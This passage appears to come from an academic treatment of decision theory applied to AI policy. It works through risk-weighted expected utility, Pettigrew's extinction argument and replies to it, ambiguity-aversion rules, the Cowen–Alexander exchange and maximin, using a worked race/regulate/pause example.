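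Some defenders of expected utility reply that drawing ticket 100 may feel worse in gamble A than in gamble C, because in A the person has given up a certain million. If regret is part of the outcome, winning nothing in A is a different outcome from winning nothing in C, and the contradiction disappears. Other defenders think the choices are a mistake.

### Buchak's rule

People who think the choices are reasonable need a different decision rule. The most developed one is risk-weighted expected utility, which the philosopher Lara Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, applies to environmental policy. The calculation starts with the worst outcome an option could have, and then adds each step up in value, multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If the possible outcomes, from worst to best, have utilities u₁, u₂ and u₃, then

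REU = u₁ + r(P(at least u₂)) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P(at least u₃)) × (u₃ − u₂)

The function r describes the person's attitude to risk and rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of a gain counts as if it were a 25% chance, while a certain gain counts in full, so the person is risk-averse.

Buchak's example is a choice of career. Suppose success as a musician is worth 10, success as a lawyer is worth 1, and failure at either is worth 0. Law school leads to success 99% of the time and music school 10% of the time. Music school has a slightly higher expected utility, 1 compared with 0.99. With r(p) = p², law school scores 0.98 and music school 0.1. Law school would still score higher if success in music were worth 90.

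The same function allows the Allais choices. Suppose $5 million is worth twice as much to someone as $1 million, so that u(0) = 0, u(1) = 1 and u(5) = 2. Gamble B scores 1 because it pays $1 million for certain. Gamble A scores 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901, so she chooses B. Gamble C scores 0.10² × 2 = 0.02 and D scores 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121, so she chooses C.

Buchak thinks rational people can have a wide range of risk attitudes. Someone pursuing a goal has reason to avoid very bad outcomes and reason to give herself a chance at very good ones, and Buchak sees no argument that settles how to weigh one against the other. But the range has limits, and a person who chose law even though she had a 98% chance of success in music would be unreasonably cautious.

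Differences in risk attitude matter much less when a gamble is repeated. Two people may disagree about whether to take a coin toss for $10 or a certain $4. If each makes the same choice hundreds of times, both will probably take the coin tosses, because the average payoff will almost certainly be close to $5. People cannot average out a gamble on human extinction, so a choice about AI is the kind in which Buchak expects risk attitudes to matter a lot.

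### Risk weighting in the worked case

In the worked case, each policy leads either to catastrophe, valued at 0, or to one good outcome, so its risk-weighted score is r(probability of avoiding catastrophe) × (value of the good outcome). With r(p) = p², racing scores 0.90² × 100 = 81, regulating 0.96² × 90 = 82.9 and pausing 0.99² × 60 = 58.8. Regulating has replaced racing as the best policy, although the credences and values are the same as in the original table. A larger exponent represents stronger risk aversion.

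| Risk function | Race | Regulate | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| r(p) = p (expected utility) | 90 | 86.4 | 59.4 |
| r(p) = p² | 81 | 82.9 | 58.8 |
| r(p) = p⁵ | 59.0 | 73.4 | 57.1 |
| r(p) = p¹⁴ | 22.9 | 50.8 | 52.1 |

Regulating becomes better than racing at an exponent of about 1.6, and pausing becomes better than regulating only at about 13. Someone with an exponent of 2 would accept a certain outcome worth 25 in place of a coin toss between the best outcome and catastrophe. Someone with an exponent of 13 would accept a certain outcome worth about 0.01, which is barely better than extinction. So moderate risk aversion supports binding rules on AI but not a halt.

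That result depends on valuing catastrophe at 0. The most risk-averse person Buchak considers reasonable has an exponent of about 2.5. For that person, pausing would be the best policy if they valued catastrophe below about −315. Under expected utility, the value had to be below −900. Someone who is risk-averse and thinks extinction is very bad could therefore support a pause without holding an extreme view on either point.

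In the previous section, regulating overtook racing at a curvature of 0.39 and pausing overtook regulating at 0.92. These curvatures correspond exactly to the exponents here. When catastrophe is worth 0 and each policy has only one good outcome, ranking the policies by pᵏ × U gives the same order as ranking them by p × U^(1/k), so an exponent of k has the same effect as a curvature of 1 − 1/k. We therefore can't tell from a person's choice among the three policies whether she gets less and less out of extra benefits or gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Choices can distinguish the two attitudes only when there are at least three possible outcomes, as in the Allais choices, or when some futures are worse than extinction.

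### How risk aversion can favour extinction

The worked case puts extinction and every comparable loss in one category. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew's *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022) separates extinction from the other losses and reaches a disturbing conclusion. It challenges longtermism, the view that people should devote most of their resources to giving humanity a long and good future. Longtermists usually defend this view by calculating expected utility. Pettigrew accepts their way of valuing futures, with total pleasure minus total pain as his main example, and changes only the decision rule.

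He considers four futures and measures their value in years of extremely happy life. In the long futures, 10 billion people are alive at any time for a billion years.

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

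A donor can spend a large sum to lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, or to raise it by the same amount through a charity that works for a peaceful end to humanity. The probabilities of the other three futures rise or fall in proportion. Under expected utility, lowering the probability of extinction is worth about a billion years of extremely happy life, while saving a hundred young children from a fatal disease would add only about 7,000 years.

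If the donor uses r(p) = p^1.5, the weight of the long happy future falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, while the weight of the long miserable future rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 7 million. Although the miserable future is 100 times less likely than the happy one, it now has nearly five times the weight. Reducing extinction risk makes both futures more likely, and the extra chance of misery outweighs the extra chance of happiness. So hastening extinction ranks first, doing nothing second, and preventing extinction last.

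An exponent of 1.5 isn't extreme. In Pettigrew's example, a birdwatcher with this exponent who enjoys every new species equally is indifferent between seeing 35 new species for certain and having an even chance of seeing 100 or none. A person with an exponent of 2 favours regulation in the worked case because it makes extinction less likely, but in Pettigrew's model the same person would pay to make extinction more likely.

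Pettigrew finds that at exponents of 1.5 and above, the result holds whatever the probability of extinction, but it is more sensitive to the value of the happy future. At 1.5 the result reverses if that future is more than about 2.5 times as good as he assumes, as it might be if art and science have value beyond the pleasure they bring. At 1.6 it would have to be more than 8 times as good. If the probability of the miserable future were 1 in 30 million instead of 1 in 10 million, a donor with an exponent of 1.5 would go back to preventing extinction. Nobody can estimate the probability of a billion years of misery to within a factor of three, so the model's result at that exponent deserves little trust.

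Pettigrew doesn't recommend that anyone act on the argument. He expects many readers to treat it as a reason to reject longtermist values or the moral theory behind them, and says he doesn't know what conclusion to draw. Some readers have blamed Buchak's rule instead, arguing that most people would think it insane to destroy the world over a 1 in 10 million risk of a terrible future. Pettigrew accepts that many people would, but points out that expected utility also gives advice they would find strange when the future is this large.

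### Replies to the extinction argument

In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (2024), a reply to Pettigrew in the same issue of *The Monist*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that even if strong risk aversion is justified, it doesn't follow that people should work towards extinction. Someone mainly worried about a long miserable future can try to prevent its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. For any given reduction in the probability of misery, replacing misery with a good or middling future is better than replacing it with extinction, whatever a person's risk attitude. Preventing dictatorship would probably also be easier than persuading everyone to stop having children, and it would help people alive today.

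They also doubt that anyone could hasten extinction without making misery more likely. Voluntary extinction would need everyone to cooperate. The other ways they list are burning fossil fuels to trigger a climate catastrophe, building weapons for a great-power war, and speeding up progress towards advanced AI. All of these could leave survivors worse off. AI, for example, might disempower humanity without killing everyone. So a person who accepted all of Pettigrew's numbers would still have no reason to favour racing.

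These replies are persuasive objections to the practical recommendation, but they don't show that risk aversion favours survival in principle. If a donor could only raise or lower the probability of extinction, with the effects Pettigrew assumes, his argument would still hold.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh then describe a problem case for the rule. Two planets share the same fate, with a 30% chance of dystopia and a 70% chance of utopia. A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an empty planet 0. With r(p) = p², the gamble on one planet scores −2, so a risk-averse humanity would rather end civilisation on a planet than accept the gamble there. Humanity can go extinct now, which leaves the other planet to its fate, or wait for a technology that has a 50% chance of allowing it to end civilisation on both. Going extinct now scores −2. Waiting scores −15.5 because it lowers the chance of utopia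 on the other planet from 70% to 35%, and squaring reduces the smaller chance by a larger proportion. Under the rule, humanity should therefore go extinct now, even though it would want to use the technology if it had it.

They leave open whether this is a strong reason to abandon the rule. It matters for AI because some people support a pause to gain options, such as the ability to stop a dangerous system later, and someone who uses Buchak's rule may not always value such options.

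Whether risk aversion favors a policy therefore depends on which outcome is worst and which policy makes that outcome more likely. Suppose, in the worked case, that enforcing a pause would take so much surveillance that it had a 1% chance of ending in a permanent tyranny worth −1,000. This 1% is taken from the probability of state 1, and the results of racing and regulating stay the same. With r(p) = p², the score for pausing falls from 58.8 to 37.7, and greater risk aversion lowers it further. No exponent above 1 makes pausing the best policy. If racing carried the risk of tyranny instead, risk aversion would be a stronger reason against racing. Two people who call themselves cautious about AI may disagree because one most fears extinction and the other most fears a world government that nobody can remove.

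### Whose attitude to risk should count

A person choosing a career can use her own risk attitude, but a government or company that develops AI takes a risk on behalf of everyone. If several attitudes are reasonable, the government or company needs to know which one to use.

In discussing climate change, Buchak proposes that people choosing for someone whose risk attitude is unknown should assume the most risk-avoidant attitude that is still reasonable. Her example is a carpool driver who finds that the back seatbelts are broken. He needs the passengers' permission to drive without fixing the belts, but not to fix them and arrive late, even if they would all have preferred to leave on time. Choosing an ice cream flavour for a friend is different, because no flavour is the safe default and a weak guess about his tastes is good enough.

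Nobody can ask future people about their risk attitudes, so Buchak concludes that climate policy should be very risk-avoidant. In her example, unrestricted industry carries a 5% chance of drastic warming, which has a utility of −10,000 for future people, and otherwise gives them 500. Limiting emissions cuts that chance to 1% but otherwise gives them 0. The expected utilities are −25 for industry and −100 for limits, so an expected-utility maximiser would allow the emissions. For a future person with a risk exponent above about 1.2, limiting emissions is better.

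Buchak's rough guess is that it is reasonable to care up to about five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half, which corresponds to an exponent of about 2.5. She rules out putting all the weight on the worst outcome, because that leaves no room for venturesomeness. With an exponent of 2.5, the worked case gives 76.8 for racing, 81.3 for regulating and 58.5 for pausing. Her proposal would therefore favour regulating, at least when catastrophe is valued at 0.

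Applying the proposal to AI is harder than this calculation suggests. In Buchak's climate example, future people bear most of the harm, and present people mainly lose some economic benefits. She leaves open what to do when a policy could be wonderful for present people and terrible for future people, particularly if present people are willing to take risks. On Bostrom's account of longevity, racing to build superintelligence is such a policy.

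Pettigrew thinks Buchak's default is too strict, because someone would have no good complaint about others taking a risk for her if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that she would reject it. He prefers to combine everyone's risk attitudes and give the more cautious ones extra weight. In his example, the leader of eight climbers roped together below a dangerous stretch of mountain has no time to consult them, but she knows five would go on and three would rather turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. He also thinks a government may build nuclear power stations even if a few reasonable people find them too dangerous.

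Kowalczyk and Venkatesh agree that many people would want the leader to turn back, but they suggest the simpler explanation that she shouldn't expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This would also explain why a doctor may perform a risky operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing the patient's general attitude to risk. Häggström's objection to building superintelligence without majority consent is similar. If consent is what matters, calculating an average risk attitude for humanity would not make it acceptable to race.

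They add that a policy can change which people exist and what those people's attitudes to risk are. Suppose a woman can have a child now, who would grow up cautious and has an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life. Or she can wait and have a different child, who would grow up to love risk and is certain to have a satisfactory life. If she has the first child, that child's attitude implies that she should have waited. If she waits, the second child's attitude implies that she should not have. So if she defers to the people her choice affects, either choice will be wrong by that standard. Policies on AI may also affect who is born and how much they like risk.

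Mogensen's more fundamental objection is that respecting people's risk attitudes means considering each person's own prospects, not a total for the group. Suppose Afryea and Beom-seok both make the Allais choices. One policy gives Afryea gamble A and Beom-seok gamble D, while another gives Afryea B and Beom-seok C. Both people prefer the second policy. But for every ticket, the two policies pay out the same pair of prizes and differ only in who gets which. Someone who applied a risk attitude to the group's total welfare, as Pettigrew proposes, would therefore be indifferent between the policies, even though both people prefer the second.

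In *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), a reply to an earlier draft of Mogensen's paper, Pettigrew says that a decision-maker mainly has to justify to people her choice of risk attitude, not her final decision. Suppose two people would each rather have 2 units for certain than an even chance of 5 or nothing, and a gamble always gives 5 to one of them and nothing to the other. A utilitarian would take the gamble, because the total is always 5 instead of 4. She could tell them that she used their risk attitudes but applied them to the total, while each of them considered only their own share.

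Mogensen finds this unconvincing. In the case of Afryea and Beom-seok, every ticket gives the same total, so the decision-maker would be indifferent whatever risk attitude she used. Telling them that she had used their attitude would not answer their complaint, because their attitude made no difference.

Weighing each person's own prospects creates a different problem for decisions about extinction. A person who might never be born has no level of welfare in the outcomes where she doesn't exist, so her risk-weighted prospects can't be calculated. Some philosophers give non-existence a welfare of zero, but Mogensen doesn't find it credible that a non-existent person has any level of welfare. He concludes that respect for risk attitudes may apply only to people who are certain to exist, and that any duty to protect possible future people needs a different basis.

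For AI policy, this would leave mainly the people alive today. Governments could ask them about their risk attitudes, but the answers might not favour much caution. In Bostrom's simplest model, a successful launch gives people 1,400 years of life instead of 40. If both figures are treated as certain and every year is valued equally, someone with an exponent of 2.5, close to the most cautious attitude that Buchak considers reasonable, would still accept a 76% chance of immediate death.

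## Ambiguity aversion: choosing when the probability itself is uncertain

Everyone in the examples so far has assigned a single probability to each state of the world, even those who gave bad outcomes extra weight. But someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% may also think that a sensible person could say 1% or 50%. Decision theorists call this ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risks that people can measure from uncertainties that they can't. In an extreme example from the philosopher Jon Elster, a political scientist could name a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but hardly anyone would act on it.

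Ambiguity aversion is a preference for options with known odds over options with unknown odds. Someone may follow expected utility theory perfectly when she knows the odds and still avoid options whose odds she doesn't know.

### Ellsberg's urns

The classic evidence for ambiguity aversion comes from Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). In one of his examples, two urns hold 100 balls each, and every ball is red or black. One urn has 50 of each colour, and the player isn't told the mix in the other. She picks an urn and a colour, draws a ball, and wins $100 if the colour matches. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to draw from the urn whose mix they know.

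No single probability can explain this pattern. If she prefers the known urn whether she bets on red or black, she must think each color has less than a 50% chance of being drawn from the unknown urn. But every ball is red or black, so the two chances must add up to 100%. Curvature and Buchak's risk function can't explain the pattern either, because every bet pays $100 or nothing. With only two prizes, a person who follows either rule takes the bet she thinks is more likely to win.

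Ellsberg's better-known example uses one urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The player chooses between the first two bets below, then separately between the last two.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
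| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People commonly bet on red rather than black, but on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow". Within each pair, a yellow ball pays the same whichever bet the player takes, so under the sure-thing principle, adding yellow should not change the choice between red and black. It does because it changes which bet has known odds. A bet on black alone could have anything from 0 to 60 winning balls, but a bet on "black or yellow" has exactly 60.

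Ellsberg put his bets to leading decision theorists and let them think their answers over. The economists Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu followed the sure-thing principle. Others, including Savage, who had formulated the principle, violated it and stood by their choices. A minority preferred the unknown odds, and Ellsberg considered them just as reasonable as the majority.

### Judging each option by its worst probability

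Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, explain the urn choices by supposing that a person with too little information to settle on one probability considers a whole set of them. She then judges each option by the member of the set that makes it look worst:

Value(option) = the minimum, over every P in C, of EU_P(option)

Here C is the set of probabilities that she admits, and EU_P(option) is the option's expected utility if P is right. The rule is called maxmin expected utility because she chooses the option with the highest minimum expected utility. In the 90-ball urn, the lowest possible chance of winning is a third for a bet on red, zero for black, a third for red or yellow, and two thirds for black or yellow, so she makes the common choices. Maximin over outcomes is a different rule, which ignores probabilities. It ranks Ellsberg's bets equally,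 since each might pay nothing.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person chooses as if she followed their rule if and only if her preferences meet a short list of conditions. Most of these are standard. The distinctive one is uncertainty aversion, which requires that if she is indifferent between two gambles, she likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. Suppose she tosses a fair coin to decide whether to bet on red or black in the unknown urn. Her chance of winning is exactly 50% whatever the urn contains, so the mixture removes the ambiguity. People have few such hedges against extinction. For example, if one country races to build AI while another pauses, a catastrophe caused by the first would kill the people of both.

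Suppose two people both put the risk from racing at 10%, divided among the four states as in the original table. They also agree on how pessimistic or optimistic a reasonable person could be.

| Estimate | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Race | Regulate | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 50% | 15% | 33% | 2% | 50 | 58.5 | 58.8 |
| Best guess | 90% | 6% | 3% | 1% | 90 | 86.4 | 59.4 |
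| Optimistic | 99% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 99 | 89.1 | 59.7 |

The last three columns give each policy's expected utility if that row's estimate is right. If one of the two people uses only the best guess, she will race. If the other uses maxmin expected utility, he will use the pessimistic estimate in the top row, which is the worst one for every policy, and he will pause. They agree about the best guess, the range around it, the value of every outcome and the effects of every policy.

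His choice of pausing over regulating is fragile. If the pessimistic estimate put 16% on state 2 and 32% on state 3, instead of 15% and 33%, regulating would score 59.4 and come first, and nobody can know these probabilities to within a percentage point. His rejection of racing is much firmer. Racing scores higher than regulating only when state 1 is more than nine times as probable as state 2. State 1 is 15 times as probable on the best guess, but little more than three times as probable on the pessimistic estimate.

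### Mixing the worst case with other estimates

Someone who uses maxmin expected utility pays attention only to the most alarming estimate that she admits, which most people would find too gloomy. The economist Leonid Hurwicz had suggested a milder rule in 1951, in which a person mixes the worst and best cases:

Value(option) = α × (worst-case expected utility) + (1 − α) × (best-case expected utility)

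In the worked case, racing scores 99 − 49α, regulating 89.1 − 30.6α and pausing 59.7 − 0.9α. Racing scores highest when α is below about 0.54, regulating when it is between about 0.54 and 0.99, and pausing when it is higher.

These thresholds depend on which danger the person is unsure about. Suppose ten percentage points of the pessimistic estimate moved from state 2 (AI is safe only if people build it slowly) to state 3 (AI is safe only if nobody builds it), leaving 5% on state 2 and 43% on state 3. The worst-case risk from racing would still be 50%, but regulating would never rank first, and she would switch directly from racing to pausing at an α of about 0.82.

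The alpha rule has an odd feature for anyone who has a best guess, which is that the guess plays no part in it. A person with α at 0.5 treats the range from 1% to 50% as if the risk were about 25%. She would make the same choice if her best guess were 2% or 40%. Ellsberg's own rule keeps the best guess and mixes it with the worst case:

Value(option) = ρ × (best-guess expected utility) + (1 − ρ) × (worst-case expected utility)

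The number ρ measures her confidence in her best guess. In the worked case, she races if ρ is above about 0.70, regulates if it is between about 0.01 and 0.70, and pauses only if it is close to zero. This rule fits Ellsberg's description of how people behave. They act as if the worst were somewhat more likely than their best estimate implies, without expecting it.

### The smooth model

In maxmin expected utility, a large set of probabilities can mean either that someone knows very little or that she is very cautious. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, object that this makes it impossible to change a person's attitude to ambiguity while keeping her information the same. If the set contains only the probabilities she thinks possible, the rule makes her as averse to ambiguity as possible, because she considers only the worst case.

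Their solution is to give her credences about the estimates themselves. One of their examples is a manager whose experts disagree about a venture's chance of success, and who trusts some of the experts more than others. An option's value is then

V(option) = Σ μ(P) × φ(EU_P(option))

where μ(P) is her credence that estimate P is the right one. The function φ turns each expected utility into a score, in much the same way that a utility function turns money into utility. If φ is a straight line, she averages the estimates and follows ordinary expected utility. If φ flattens out as expected utility rises, she dislikes options that look good on one estimate and terrible on another. The more sharply φ curves, the closer her choices come to those of maxmin expected utility.

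Suppose three advisers give a government the three estimates in the table, and the government thinks the pessimist has a 9% chance of being right, the adviser with the best guess 51%, and the optimist 40%. The average risk from racing is still 10%. With a linear φ, racing scores 90, regulating 85 and pausing 59.5. Klibanoff and colleagues also derive a version with a single parameter, φ(x) = −e^(−ax)/a, in which a larger a means more ambiguity aversion. With this φ, regulating overtakes racing when a reaches about 0.054, and pausing overtakes regulating when a reaches about 2.9.

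The parameters α, ρ and a can't be compared directly, but the urns put them on a common scale. If drawing red brings the best outcome in the worked case and drawing black brings catastrophe, a person's aversion to ambiguity can be measured by how many red balls a known urn of 100 would need for them to find it exactly as good as the unknown urn. Someone who doesn't mind ambiguity would say 50, and the more averse a person is, the lower their number. The table shows the answers at which the best policy changes, assuming the person considers every mix of balls in the unknown urn possible and, in the smooth model, equally likely.

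| Rule | Racing gives way to regulating | Regulating gives way to pausing |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha rule | 46 red balls | 1 |
| Ellsberg's rule | 35 | fewer than 1 |
| Smooth model | 31 | fewer than 2 |

So in this example, a mild or moderate dislike of unknown odds is enough to change the preferred policy from racing to regulation. To prefer a pause, a person has to regard a bet on the unknown urn as almost certainly lost. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveys the many other rules economists have proposed for beliefs that no single probability can express. None has won the general acceptance that expected utility once had.

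### What a stated 10% leaves out

If an urn has 10 red balls in every 100, the chance of drawing a red one is 10%. A 10% chance of catastrophe from AI is a judgement, and two people may reach that figure with very different amounts of confidence. Klibanoff and colleagues imagine someone whose best guess of a chance is 20%, but who thinks she should be more careful than if she knew the chance was 20%, as in a lottery, because her guess is much less informed. Asking her only for the probability would not reveal this reasoning.

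Confidence in a probability could grow with evidence. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, study a version of the smooth model in which the person believes that data could eventually reveal the true probabilities, as enough draws from Ellsberg's urn would reveal its contents. People can't estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe from repeated catastrophes, but they can gather evidence on the facts that distinguish the four states, such as whether safety methods keep working as systems become more capable. That evidence may be least informative where people need it most because, as Anthropic points out, the worst scenarios could look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist.

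One test is to ask what she would do if she learned that the risk was exactly 10%, with the remaining probability divided as in the best guess. If she would switch from supporting regulation to racing, her choice depended on ambiguity. If she wouldn't switch, her choice must rest on something else, such as a very low value for catastrophe or strong risk aversion. If it did depend on ambiguity, a study that left her best guess at 10% but convinced her to rule out 50% could change her policy, though it would make no difference to someone who uses only the best guess.

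### When ambiguity aversion favours building AI

In the worked case, only the danger from AI is ambiguous, so an ambiguity-averse person leans towards caution. But people are also unsure about the benefits. Suppose successful racing could be worth anywhere from 60 to 140, with 100 as the best guess. The worst-case score for racing then falls from 50 to 30. This gives an ambiguity-averse person another reason to keep the world as it is, even though she might be giving up a large benefit.

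Uncertainty about what the policies do can push her the other way. A worldwide pause on AI would be as unfamiliar as superintelligence in some respects. She may think that developers could secretly evade it, so that in the worst case it fails in states 2 and 3 and delivers only the present world in state 1. With the pessimistic probabilities, pausing then scores 0.50 × 60 = 30, and regulating comes first at 58.5. If she thinks that developers could also evade regulation, so that it fails in state 2, regulating scores 0.50 × 90 = 45, and racing has the best worst case, at 50. Each policy then has a 50% chance of catastrophe in its worst case, and racing has the best outcome if catastrophe is avoided. Even under the most ambiguity-averse rule, she would then choose to build as fast as possible, because she doesn't trust governments to enforce the alternatives.

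A similar thing happens with spending on safety. In his simulations of how much to spend on reducing AI risk, Jones worked out the best budget for each run separately, as if the planner knew the true figures. A planner who had to choose one budget by maxmin expected utility would consider every combination of figures in Jones's ranges. For any budget, the worst combination has a high risk that spending does nothing to reduce. The money would be wasted, so she would spend nothing. Most people would regard this as a defect in the rule, or as a reason to keep implausible estimates out of the ranges.

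Ambiguity aversion therefore favours whichever option a person thinks she understands best. Someone who sees pausing as leaving things as they are will want to pause. For the same reason, a person who sees technological progress as normal and a global ban as an untested experiment may want to keep building.

### Ambiguity in economic models of AI

Jones's earlier model of how long to run a dangerous AI gives the cautious result more clearly. In his example with log utility, the best running time was 40 years at a 1% annual risk of extinction and zero at 2%. Suppose someone thinks the two risks are equally likely. Under expected utility, she should run the AI for about seven and a half years, at a total risk of about 11%. Under maxmin expected utility, she should never switch it on, because 2% is the worse estimate for every plan that involves running it. She would refuse even if she thought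 1% was far more likely, as long as she still considered 2% possible.

Knightian uncertainty also plays a small part in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), which models two rivals racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Tan proposes making developers liable for the harm their systems cause, although nobody could collect damages after human extinction. He argues that liability would still help because smaller disasters and extinction would both come from the same failure to control the system. A developer who doesn't know how likely each outcome is can't safely ignore the extreme one, so a penalty that deters unsafe deployment reduces the chance of both.

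This reply works best if developers dislike ambiguity. A company head who puts most of the weight on the best case (a low α) would be less afraid of liability and more willing to deploy. Growiec and Prettner think the people likely to make such decisions have an unusually low aversion to existential risk. If they are also unusually tolerant of ambiguity, liability would have the weakest effect on the people it most needs to deter.

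### Cowen and Alexander on radical uncertainty

Radical uncertainty has also served as an argument for going ahead with AI. The economist Tyler Cowen makes this argument in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He argues that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had much idea what these would bring, but people were right to adopt them, and that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI either. He answers predictions of a high extinction risk with "radical agnosticism" rather than a lower estimate. On this view, every specific scenario is unlikely and extinction is just one more distant possibility. He adds that people who keep arguing about the subject become more pessimistic, because it is easier to describe destruction than to explain how a complicated world will hold together. He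 concludes that "we should take the plunge" while continuing to work on making AI safer.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in the Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because nobody has any idea what will happen, things will be fine. Alexander looks for a better argument and considers three candidates.

Cowen might mean that the risk from AI must be low because no major invention has ever wiped out humanity. Alexander answers that AI could equally be grouped with cases where a more intelligent species succeeded an earlier one, and that by his count the earlier species died out every time. The record of inventions is also weaker evidence than it looks, since nobody would be here to study it if one of them had killed everyone.

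Or Cowen might mean that extinction is one of perhaps a hundred possible futures and therefore has a probability of about 1%. Alexander objects with the example of a hundred-mile alien starship approaching Earth. Its crew might want to trade, study people, convert them to a religion, or kill them, and thinking of more possible motives wouldn't make killing less likely.

The remaining candidate is the rule that people should treat a danger as zero until somebody proves it exists. Alexander compares this rule to early reassurances that there was no evidence of the new coronavirus spreading between humans, which were true only because nobody had yet done the studies.

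Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't justify a low probability. But his suggestion that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it 50% has a problem similar to that of counting futures. If a person gives each of the four states in the worked case 25%, racing scores 25, while regulating and pausing tie at 45. If she splits state 1 into three, according to how quickly the benefits of safe AI arrive, and gives the six resulting states equal probabilities, racing scores 50, regulating 60 and pausing 50. Her scores changed although she learned nothing, because she described the same possibilities differently. Representing ignorance by a range of probabilities avoids this, but she then needs one of the rules above to choose.

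Cowen's post also makes a much stronger argument, which none of the three candidates covers. He considers the objection that nobody would board a plane if they had no idea whether it could land, and answers that staying on the ground isn't possible. Americans have lived through a long period of relative safety without radical technological change, and he expects it to end whatever they decide about AI. He also expects other countries, China in particular, to build it if America waits, and sees no realistic prospect of international cooperation. If so, every option has unknown odds, and ambiguity aversion gives no special reason to pause. Racing came first by the same reasoning once regulation and pausing might both fail.

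That argument depends on how the uncertainties compare, and Cowen doesn't compare them. A world without more capable AI could still suffer wars and upheaval, but its worst case seems less likely to include extinction than the worst case of racing. If so, someone who dislikes unknown odds still has a reason to prefer the slower policies. Claims that a pause would fail or succeed need their own evidence.

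The two also seem to differ about the probability itself. Alexander puts the chance of AI causing human extinction at 33%. Cowen gives no figure in his post, but according to an interview quoted in Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, he has never been convinced that AI will destroy the world. According to the episode description he reproduces in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he also argues that worried people need a more convincing case and are too willing to give the state more power to reduce a risk that is far from certain. So even if Cowen accepted everything Alexander wrote about uncertainty, he could still oppose a pause, because he thinks catastrophe is unlikely and a more powerful state is dangerous.

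## Maximin, regret and the possibility that a rival builds first

The rules discussed so far all need probabilities, or at least a range of them. Someone who thinks nobody knows enough about advanced AI to give even a range can still use maximin, which requires only a list of possible outcomes and a ranking of them from best to worst. She chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Unlike the similarly named maxmin expected utility, maximin uses no probabilities.

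### Maximin in the worked case

Maximin ranks all three policies equally in the worked case, because catastrophe comes in state 4 whatever people do, making the worst outcome 0 under every policy. If we leave out state 4, pausing wins, because its worst outcome is then the present world, worth 60, while racing and regulating could each still end in catastrophe.

It is odd that state 4 matters, because its outcome is the same under every policy. Under the sure-thing principle, such a state should be ignored, so maximin violates that principle here. A disaster that no AI policy could prevent, such as an asteroid strike, is always possible, so strict maximin would hardly ever favour one policy over another on the basis of extinction.

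An obvious fix is to break the tie by the next-worst outcome, but two ways of doing this give opposite answers. Suppose she lists one outcome for each state, from worst to best. Racing gives 0, 0, 0, 100, regulating gives 0, 0, 90, 90, and pausing gives 0, 60, 60, 60. Pausing has the highest second-worst outcome, so it wins. But if she counts identical outcomes only once, racing gives 0 or 100, regulating 0 or 90, and pausing 0 or 60. Racing now has the highest second-worst outcome, so she should build as fast as possible.

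Counting state by state is more sensible because it gives the same answer with or without state 4, and it distinguishes a policy that ends in catastrophe in three states from one that does so in only one.

### Harsanyi's two job offers

Maximin is best known from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in which the philosopher John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. He argued that they would use maximin and so judge each society by how well its worst-off members live. To break ties, he compared the second-worst-off people, then the third-worst-off, which is the state-by-state method applied to people.

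In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, the economist John Harsanyi (1975) replied with the example of someone in New York who has two job offers. One is tedious and badly paid but in New York, and the other is excellent but requires a flight to Chicago the next day. The worst outcome of choosing the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, which is worse than a poor job. Under maximin she should therefore take the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however much she prefers the other. Harsanyi adds that anyone who took the rule seriously could never cross a street.

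He faults maximin for making a choice depend entirely on an unlikely event, however small its probability. In the worked case without state 4, pausing wins whether the combined probability of states 2 and 3 is 9% or one in a billion. Evidence that AI was becoming safer would make no difference to someone using the rule unless it ruled out catastrophe altogether.

The objection is most damaging when people know the odds. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* traces worst-case rules to two separate ideas. One is that people who can't assign sharp probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The other is that worse scenarios deserve more attention. The passenger to Chicago has crash statistics, so only the second idea could justify her staying in New York, and only in an extreme form.

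### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's rule

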